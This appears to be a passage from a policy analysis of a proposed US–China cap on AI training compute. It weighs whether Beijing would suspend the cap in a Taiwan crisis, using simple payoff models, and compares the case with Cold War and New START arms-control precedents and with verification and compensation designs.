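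If China received all its compensation in advance, it would have almost no reason not to suspend the cap. Few negotiators would agree to that, but compensation in chips comes close. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts for several years, so China could still use a chip that Washington licensed in the cap's second year if it suspended the cap in the fourth. Beijing would stand to lose only the chips not yet delivered. Tariff cuts and computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad work differently, because they can be withdrawn.

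The formula also applies if China suspends only inspections and continues to observe the limit. Suppose that admitting inspectors imposes a burden of 2 a year on China. Over 18 months, suspending inspections removes a burden of 3, which brings the total gain to 5 + 3 = 8. If Washington responds by stopping compensation worth 10 a year, China loses 15 + 1 = 16, and the suspension is a mistake. If Washington keeps paying, China loses only 1. Beijing would therefore have to guess how Washington would react, and it might remember how Clinton backed down over China's trade status.

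Nobody knows how much Beijing values compensation in chips, but it may be less than Washington assumes. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the American offer nearly matched Huawei's estimated output for the year. Yet Chinese customs was still blocking the shipments in September.

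Beijing may have been protecting Huawei's sales, or holding out for better chips. Either way, it went without a large amount of compute it could have had, which suggests that a promise of H200s would not have kept it under a cap during a crisis. Newer chips might be worth more to Beijing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, so China will not soon be able to make equivalents.

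The second formula shows how compensation affects *p*, the share of crises that lead to a suspension, in the first. If compensation is 10 a year, Beijing suspends in any crisis where the signal is worth more than 4. At 12 a year, it suspends only where the signal is worth more than 7, so raising the compensation lowers *p*. But nobody has measured how the value of a signal varies from one crisis to another, so the second formula cannot give a value for *p*.

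### Whether the cap would itself offend Beijing

Beijing counts development among its core interests, so it might see a compute cap as harm to a core interest in its own right. It might argue as it did against the American chip rule of November 2026, when a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that if Washington persisted, China would take countermeasures to safeguard its "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A cap would restrict what Chinese companies could own at home and would involve foreign inspections, while the chip rule mainly restricts what they can rent abroad.

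This objection implies a higher value of *c*, the burden of the cap. If *c* rises from 8 to 10 a year, Beijing suspends for 18 months even when the compensation is worth 12, because the gain rises to 20 while the loss stays at 19. The burden would probably also grow over time. As AI became more useful, China would lose more by forgoing each chip, while the compensation might stay at the level fixed in the treaty. In a quarrel over Taiwan, Chinese leaders could also present a suspension as taking back a right, which would add to the value of the signal at home.

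However, Beijing would have weighed most of this before signing. If it thought a cap violated China's right to development, it would most likely refuse to sign, leaving no agreement to suspend. If it did sign, it would have told its public that the cap was fair. Its handling of the H200s also suggests that it does not put more compute above every other aim, since it kept chips from its own companies for the sake of some other goal. The objection is strongest for a cap that Beijing accepted reluctantly and that left China permanently behind.

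### Washington's power over the compensation

The United States could end the bargain before China did. On 19 November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips used in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

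*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the rule's licensing threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power used in export controls. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. It is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

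The rule took effect three days after BIS put it on public display, and the comment period began only then. If Washington had been compensating China for a compute cap with rented computing power, it could have cut off much of that compensation within a few months, without a vote in Congress. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also negotiates with China on trade and AI, so he could both offer the compensation and withdraw it.

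This power can help keep the agreement in force, because a threat to stop the compensation deters Beijing only if Washington can carry it out quickly, as it evidently can. But Beijing also has to believe that the compensation will continue if it keeps the cap. In the case where the compensation is worth 12 a year, Beijing keeps the cap. If it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that Washington would end the deal during those 18 months anyway, however, it would do better to suspend first and at least get the value of the signal.

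Beijing has reason to think the chance that Washington will stop licensing chips is fairly high. Washington's chip policy has changed direction several times. The Trump administration dropped one global set of rules in May 2025, then licensed H200s for China, and then restricted remote access. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed American policy at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute, with a middle path more likely than either. The next change could have nothing to do with Taiwan. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, and evidence like that could lead Washington to stop licensing chips at any time.

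The two governments would then disagree about who had broken the bargain. According to Global Times, the Chinese ministry said the November rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. Under a cap, Beijing could make the same complaint and stop inspections in response. Outside observers might struggle to tell whether China had suspended the cap over Taiwan or over chips, particularly if an arms sale came in the same month.

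### Taiwan's own part in the supply of chips

Taiwan itself bears directly on a compute cap because it makes most of the chips a cap would count, whereas an arms sale to Taiwan is a separate issue. A Bloomberg Economics analysis carried by Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic chips at 62% and TSMC's share of contract chipmakers' revenue at 70%. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90%. The two sources probably define "most advanced" differently. The higher figure is the better guide for the chips that train and run leading AI models, since Taiwan makes virtually all of them, according to Lawfare.

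If the United States compensated China for the cap with chips, most disputes over Taiwan would have little effect on the supply, because an arms sale or a Speaker's visit does not stop a factory. A blockade of Taiwan could stop production, leaving Nvidia with few new chips to sell and the United States unable to deliver the compensation even if it wanted to. China would then lose much less by suspending the cap, at a time when suspending it would be most valuable as a signal.

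A blockade could also stop the supply of chips from Taiwan. The United States might then be unable to build up to its own higher quota, and Beijing would have less reason to accept a cap in exchange for a share of American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that America's ability to lead in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. China has already had to manage with far fewer of the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

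China would still suffer badly. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to semiconductor supply shocks, since chips go into cars, phones and many other products as well as AI data centres. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US–China conflict over Taiwan, the most extreme of five scenarios it examined, would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. A compute cap would matter so little compared with losses of that size that it would hardly affect a Chinese decision to blockade Taiwan.

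A compensated cap could also make a Taiwan crisis less likely. Some analysts have long thought that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island because China would not want to destroy a supply it relies on. Lawfare suggests that American export controls could be weakening this protection by cutting China off from the best of those chips. A cap that compensated China with TSMC chips would give Beijing a larger stake in peace across the strait. But Beijing would have to let its companies depend on those chips, and its treatment of the H200s suggests it does not want them to.

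### What would remain after a lapse

The two sides can reschedule a cancelled meeting, but the results of anything China did while the cap lapsed would remain when inspectors returned.

China could start training at once on chips it already had. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. In about twelve days, 10,000 H100s could therefore perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a total four times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. In three months, about as long as the shortest suspensions lasted, 100,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 300 times the ceiling. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be 5% of them.

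Nobody could undo such a run. A trained model is a file, which its owner can copy and hide. Beijing could promise to delete it, but inspectors could not confirm that every copy was gone. The researchers would also remember what they had learned from building it.

Chips are easier to deal with, because inspectors can count them and lock them away, but a country could acquire a great many during a long lapse. Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Total world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and would roughly quadruple in 18 months at that pace. A country whose compute grew as fast would end an 18-month lapse with about three-quarters of its compute acquired without inspection.

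China could not keep up on its own. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Eighteen months at that rate would add the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s to China's roughly two million.

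Even that figure may be too high if the cap lapses later in the decade. Huawei has relied on logic chips from TSMC and on South Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

If China stopped observing its limit, Washington would come under strong pressure to drop its own. Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, so most of the new chips in a lapse would probably be American. For anyone who fears advanced AI whoever builds it, this could be the worst consequence of a suspension over Taiwan. It also gives Beijing a good reason not to suspend the cap, since China could end up further behind than it was under the cap. This risk is part of *r* in the formula. When the compensation is worth 10 a year, increasing *r* from 1 to 3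 is enough to make Beijing keep the cap.

The harm from a lapse would depend on the cap's purpose. If the aim was to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, a three-month lapse might lose a few months of that time. If the aim was to prevent anyone from ever building a system beyond human control, one successful training run during the lapse could defeat it. Extra chips bought during the lapse would also matter more than chips bought now. One year's purchases now soon become a small share of a fast-growing total, but under a working cap the total would hardly grow, so the extra chips' share would hardly shrink until they wore out.

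After a long lapse, China would probably own more chips than its quota allowed. Either Beijing would have to lock the surplus away under inspection, or Washington would have to accept a higher quota. Beijing might well ask for something in return for locking the chips away, as it did before resuming work on fentanyl.

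## Ways to keep a cap in force during a crisis, and the arms-control record

Washington and Moscow kept limits on nuclear weapons in place during disputes over the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Their treaties are the closest precedents for a compute cap in a Taiwan crisis, because they restricted what each side could build and some allowed foreign inspections.

### Three Cold War treaties

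Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong harbour on 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due at a summit in Moscow to sign SALT I, two agreements on long-range missiles and the defences against them. Kissinger had expected heavier bombing of North Vietnam to make the Soviet leaders cancel the summit. According to *United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), a secret State Department history that the CIA later released, he proposed that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation of a Soviet cancellation. The treasury secretary, John Connally, argued that Nixon would then take the blame. On 11 May, a Soviet minister visiting Nixon indicated that the summit was still on.

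Arkady Shevchenko, a defector who had helped prepare the summit, wrote that the Soviet leaders never seriously considered cancelling it. They were worried about Nixon's opening to China and hoped a treaty would give them time to catch up in technology. A government will evidently tolerate a great deal to get an agreement it wants. But Beijing would find a comparable provocation over Taiwan harder to ignore, because it regards Taiwan as part of China, while North Vietnam was only Moscow's ally.

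SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate in January to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Both governments still said they would observe it as long as the other did, and Reagan kept to this policy even after accusing the Soviet Union of violations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He abandoned the policy in May 1986, nearly five months after the treaty would have expired. Both sides continued to observe the main limits in practice after that, according to the reference article *SALT Treaties*.

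The quarrel over Afghanistan therefore stopped ratification but did not end the limits. When Reagan abandoned the policy, he blamed Soviet cheating.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 became possible only after Moscow dropped its demand that any deal on these missiles also include limits on long-range weapons and missile defence. In February 1987, a group of prominent American visitors told the Soviet military chief, Marshal Akhromeyev, that this demand made progress impossible. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev then argued in a memorandum that Reagan, weakened by scandal, had less than two years left, and that only a major new initiative could produce a deal in that time. The Politburo agreed the next day to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately.

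The two leaders signed the treaty that December, with unusually intrusive inspections, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to America's 846 (National Security Archive, 2019). Gorbachev had linked the missiles only to other weapons, and he gave up that link because it was blocking something he wanted. Beijing's link between Taiwan and other subjects blocks nothing until Beijing uses it, so Chinese leaders have less reason to give it up in advance. It is also harder to separate a treaty from a dispute over territory than to separate one kind of weapon from another.

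### How New START lost its inspectors and then its limits

New START, signed in 2010, is a closer parallel to a compute cap because it combined numerical limits with inspections and because Russia suspended it over the war in Ukraine, which was outside the treaty's scope. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Before the pandemic, the two governments carried out eighteen inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

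The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In August 2022, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors had trouble getting to American sites. That November, it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission the day before it was due to start. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that he would return only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms-control talks.

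Russia stopped sending data and notifications a week later. But Putin promised to keep to the limits and did not formally withdraw, so the Biden administration kept to them as well, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Washington retaliated by withholding its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, but Russia did not readmit the inspectors.

New START's legal limits lasted almost six years after inspections stopped. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted one that covered all Russia's nuclear weapons. They also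 wanted to address the growth of China's arsenal, but China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage".

Less than a week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did. Negotiators had also discussed a six-month informal understanding, which only Moscow confirmed. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were not discussing the subject. Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

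### Losing verification and losing the limit

Russia's suspension of New START ended verification but not the limits, and for three years this was tolerable. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department could not certify that Russia had complied in 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department did not judge this a threat to American security.

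The outcome was tolerable because satellites can count missile silos and bombers, and because deploying many more nuclear warheads takes time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that loading extra warheads across the American submarine fleet would take many months, because each submarine would have to return to port. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so New START inspectors chose one missile at a base and compared its warhead count with the number their hosts had declared.

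Satellites can find large data centres, as they can missile silos. But they cannot count the chips inside, just as they cannot count warheads, or tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. A few extra warheads also make little difference between countries that have 1,550 each, while a single forbidden training run could defeat the purpose of a compute cap. Washington would therefore probably not tolerate three years without inspectors under such a cap.

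A promise like Putin's would still be worth having. If Beijing suspended inspections but said it was keeping the limit, Washington could reasonably continue part of the compensation, and the two sides could later resume without negotiating a new limit.

### How far China followed Russia's example

When China halted nuclear consultations over Taiwan in July 2024, the State Department's spokesman complained that it had "chosen to follow Russia's lead", according to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024). Both governments had stopped nuclear arms-control work because Washington was arming somebody they opposed. They also justify it similarly. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in 2023 that Moscow could not discuss arms control under "so-called compartmentalization", which he described as picking out issues that interest Americans and ignoring those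 that matter to Russia. Wang Yi made much the same point in his remark about an oasis in a desert.

China halted talks on arms control or nonproliferation over Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, long before Putin suspended New START. The United States has also held up arms control over other disputes. Carter delayed SALT II because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration broke off a dialogue with Moscow on nuclear stability, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A year later, Secretary of State Blinken said he was ready to discuss limits with Russia "irrespective of anything else going on in the world".

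The two suspensions also stopped very different things. Russia suspended a binding treaty but kept observing its limits, which restrained American weapons as well as Russian ones. China, which had no limits to observe, only called off a second meeting. It has long said that the two larger nuclear powers must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, although Xi left this condition out of his statement in Shenzhen. China kept up some contact, and in 2026 its officials quietly met Americans on the margins of multilateral gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

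Russia's conduct is therefore the better guide to how Beijing might treat a cap it had already signed. If Beijing followed Russia's example, it would turn inspectors away, say it was still observing the limit, and set a condition for their return that Washington could not accept.

### A pledge not to suspend

Shattuck proposes the most direct protection, a framework in which the two governments agree not to cancel or suspend important talks in retaliation. He also wants Beijing to separate AI and nuclear risk from its dispute over Taiwan. A compute cap could include a similar article barring either side from stopping inspections or compensation because of a dispute that the agreement does not cover. The article would also rule out the legal argument that China could suspend the cap as a countermeasure.

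A pledge not to link issues would probably not be enough. The maritime safety agreement required yearly meetings, and Beijing cancelled them anyway. Washington told Moscow that suspending New START was legally invalid, but Moscow did not reverse the suspension. A government can also stop inspections without admitting that it is linking issues. Russia first kept inspectors out by invoking a treaty provision on temporary exemptions and complaining about travel. A pledge would need to rule out such excuses, for example by guaranteeing visas and flights.

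A pledge would still make a suspension a clear breach, which could embarrass Beijing in front of other governments. Chinese officials who wanted to keep the cap could also cite the pledge in internal arguments. But it would work best in minor disputes, when Beijing had little wish to send a signal.

### Changing what China receives, and when

Paying compensation in instalments would keep some of it at stake throughout the agreement. Washington could withhold each instalment until inspectors had finished their latest round of visits. The fentanyl and tariff bargain of October 2025 is a rough precedent, since Washington could restore the tariffs if China's export controls lapsed.

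Paying compensation in instalments does little to prevent short suspensions. In the earlier invented example, compensation of 12 a year was enough to deter an 18-month suspension but not a three-month one, which gained Beijing 7 and cost it only 4. The agreement could provide that any suspension, however short, forfeits a full year's compensation. A three-month suspension would then cost 13. But this rule would make suspensions longer as well as rarer, because a Chinese government that had already lost the year's compensation would have no financial reason to return to the agreement before the year ended.

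Washington would also have to enforce the forfeit while American chip companies were asking to resume sales. Withholding benefits may not bring a government back to an agreement. It did not bring Russia back to New START, although Russia probably valued American missile data much less than China would value chips or lower tariffs.

Another approach is to compensate China only within AI, with chips, computing power rented abroad, access to American models or a lower ceiling for the United States. A quarrel over farm goods or steel would then be less likely to spread to the cap. Negotiators did something similar in SALT I. Brezhnev proposed ceilings of 62 missile submarines with 950 launchers for the Soviet Union and 41 submarines with 656 launchers for the United States. Moscow would have to retire older missiles to reach its ceiling. Washington, which was ahead in other weapons that the agreement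 did not limit, accepted the proposal in principle.

Unequal numbers still caused trouble. Secretary of State William Rogers feared that they would look bad, and Chinese leaders would have the same worry about a quota below America's. When Kissinger first suggested that the Soviet Union could have more submarines, the Soviet ambassador told him, "There must be some angle."

China might want American restraint more than American chips. Trump said in November 2026 that when he asks Beijing to stop building nuclear weapons, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 of his own. The equivalent in a compute deal would be a lower cap on American compute. This would reduce the inequality that made compensation necessary, but Washington would have to give up some of its lead.

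Offering only AI-related concessions in return for the cap would protect it more from trade disputes than from a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022 even though no bargain had linked the two issues.

### Keeping inspections going during a quarrel

Beijing would find it harder to disrupt monitoring that required no meetings. Under SALT II, which had no inspectors, each side watched the other with satellites and intercepted the signals that missiles sent during tests. Each promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide what it was doing. The treaty also made weapons easier to count from a distance. Once either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type was counted as carrying several.

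The Federation of American Scientists considers on-site inspections by American, Russian or Chinese officials implausible for now. It points to a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which governments would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track bombers. A compute cap could borrow the counting rule from SALT II and assume that every building drawing more than a certain amount of power is full of the best available chips. Many data centres hold less computing power than this rule would assume, so China would have a reason to invite inspectors to verify the lower amount.

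Remote monitoring still could not show what the chips were doing. Sealed instruments inside data centres might be able to, if engineers could build ones that neither government could fool. Beijing could unplug them, but Washington would then know that verification had stopped. If Beijing stopped transmitting the data but left the instruments running, inspectors could read the record when they returned to find out what China had trained in the meantime.

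A notice period would instead delay a suspension. Either government could be required to give 90 days' notice before stopping inspections and to admit inspectors until then. Beijing could protest at once by giving notice, then quietly withdraw it if the dispute eased. Two of its suspensions over Taiwan, in 1995 and 2011, lasted about three months or less. Notice has a precedent in treaty withdrawals, as the United States gave six months' notice before it left the INF Treaty in August 2019.

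Suspension is harder to slow down. Only a week passed between Putin's speech and Russia's formal suspension of New START. Beijing could also give notice after every arms sale, keeping the cap constantly close to suspension, or use the 90-day notice period to prepare a large training run. The notice period would be most useful if Beijing wanted to show anger without losing its compensation.

### Bringing in more countries

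The climate talks that Beijing halted in 2022 were with Washington alone. If the cap had many members, suspending it would offend other governments too. Shattuck thinks other countries, seeing both dangers and benefits in AI, might press Beijing to work with Washington despite the disputes between the two. An international agency could also send inspectors from other countries, so Chinese officials would not have to host Americans while Washington was arming Taiwan.

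More members would also bring more disputes. Japan, an obvious candidate, had its own dispute with Beijing over Taiwan in late 2025. Trying to add countries can also prevent an agreement. Putin made British and French participation a condition for returning to New START, and Washington did not accept his offer on the treaty's limits, probably in part because it wanted to address China's arsenal.

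Inspectors would need sales records from Taiwan's chipmakers, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse to let Taiwan join as a state. The agency might still be able to get the records directly from TSMC.

### A cap without compensation

Washington and Beijing could avoid compensation if both wanted the cap for their own safety. Beijing could still suspend the cap to frighten Washington, but it would be giving up its own protection, and the two sides would have no separate benefits to quarrel over. Moscow's decision to sign SALT I despite the mining of Haiphong supports this idea, since Soviet leaders wanted the agreement for their own reasons.

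Shared fear does not always protect inspections, though. In January 2022, Russia joined the four other recognised nuclear powers in affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Thirteen months later, it suspended New START. Russia probably still feared nuclear war, but it may have calculated that turning inspectors away would not cause one and would worry Americans more than Russians. China could reason the same way about AI, much as it seems to have done about military safety talks.

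The undefined "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen suggest that neither government is yet frightened enough of AI to accept a strict cap for its own sake. An accident that badly frightened both might change that. Shattuck suspects that only a real crisis would make Beijing separate Taiwan from other issues.

### The trade-off in a broader bargain

Adding benefits from outside AI makes it easier for China to accept a cap, but each new issue brings quarrels of its own. Suppose that the cap burdens China by 8 a year and that each outside benefit is worth 4. Suppose also that Taiwan creates a 4% chance each year that the cap breaks down, and that every added issue creates a further 3% chance, because a quarrel over that issue would stop the cap too. If these risks are independent, the results are:

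| Outside issues in the bargain | China's yearly gain | Chance the cap lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 66% |
| One | −4 | 49% |
| Two | 0 | 36% |
| Three | 4 | 27% |
| Four | 8 | 20% |

China would refuse the caps that are most likely to last. It would gain from signing only if the deal also covered three or more outside issues, and a cap tied to that many has about a one-in-four chance of surviving the decade.

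To soften the trade-off, negotiators should also prefer one large benefit to several small ones, because each issue linked to the cap leaves it more exposed. With the invented numbers, if Washington offered one benefit worth 12 instead of three worth 4 each, China would gain just as much, but the cap's chance of lasting would be 49% instead of 27%.

Generous compensation also makes Beijing more reluctant to suspend the cap over Taiwan, an advantage the table leaves out. If compensation of 12 a year cut the yearly risk from Taiwan from 4% to 1%, the chance of survival would be 36% with three issues and 67% with one. Compensation does much less to reduce the risk from quarrels that Washington starts, such as a new tariff dispute.

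A single benefit large enough to compensate China might be hard to find. The obvious candidates are advanced chips and a lower American ceiling, and both would meet strong resistance in Washington. Spreading the compensation over several issues would make a cap politically easier to sign, but the president could then struggle to keep it in force.

### Why Beijing would give up a useful tool

Suspending cooperation lets Beijing show anger without using force, so it would want something in return for promising not to suspend a cap. Gorbachev separated the proposals in his arms-control package when he became convinced that he could not get a treaty otherwise. Washington could try to recreate that situation by refusing to sign any cap that compensates Beijing but lets it suspend the agreement over Taiwan. This would work only if Beijing wanted the compensation badly and believed that Washington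 would walk away.

Beijing would give up little if the promise covered only the inspections. It could still cancel leaders' meetings, suspend other channels, or rely on drills and sanctions, as it did in December 2025.

A promise by both governments not to use the cap in other disputes could also protect China. Shattuck points out that Washington might make a trade deal conditional on fewer Chinese military operations around Taiwan. Under the promise, an American president could not stop China's compensation because of a Chinese exercise in the Taiwan Strait. China might value that protection, since it has complained about American tariffs and chip controls.

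Chinese leaders would dislike saying in public that any agreement was exempt from disputes over a core interest such as Taiwan. An unpublished understanding might be easier for them to accept, but breaking it would embarrass Beijing less than breaking a public commitment, and members of Congress who could not read it would have little reason to trust it. A public rule that did not mention Taiwan, such as one requiring inspections to continue during "any dispute outside this agreement", could give both sides most of what they needed.

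### What Washington could promise about Taiwan

Beijing might offer to protect the cap in return for American restraint over Taiwan. Trump has already shown some interest in such bargains. He told Fox News in May 2026 that his decision on the pending arms package "depends on China" (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

A president could keep such a promise for a while by holding back arms sales, but he could not bind Congress or his successors. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Taiwan also creates pressure for sales. In May 2026, its parliament approved $25 billion for American weapons, though its president had wanted nearly $40 billion.

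A promise of fewer arms sales to Taiwan would also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. If Beijing had accepted the cap partly in return for that promise, the next sale would break the bargain, and Beijing would have a much better justification for suspending inspections.

The Senate could prevent a cap from becoming a treaty, since ratification requires a two-thirds vote. A president could avoid the vote by making a political commitment instead, as Carter and Reagan did with the limits in SALT II. That arrangement lasted about six years, but Reagan ended it with a statement, and any later president could end a cap the same way. A suspension would also make a replacement harder to approve. In February 2023, three senior Democratic senators warned that Russia's compliance with New START would be "critical" when the Senate considered any future treaty with Moscow.

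During a dispute over Taiwan, Washington could more credibly promise to keep providing what it had offered in exchange for the cap as long as China kept admitting inspectors. It could also state in writing, before anyone signed, that arms sales and congressional visits would continue. Beijing would object, but it could not later claim that the first arms sale had changed the terms. If Beijing refused to sign with that statement attached, Washington would learn how Beijing meant to use the cap before shipping any chips.
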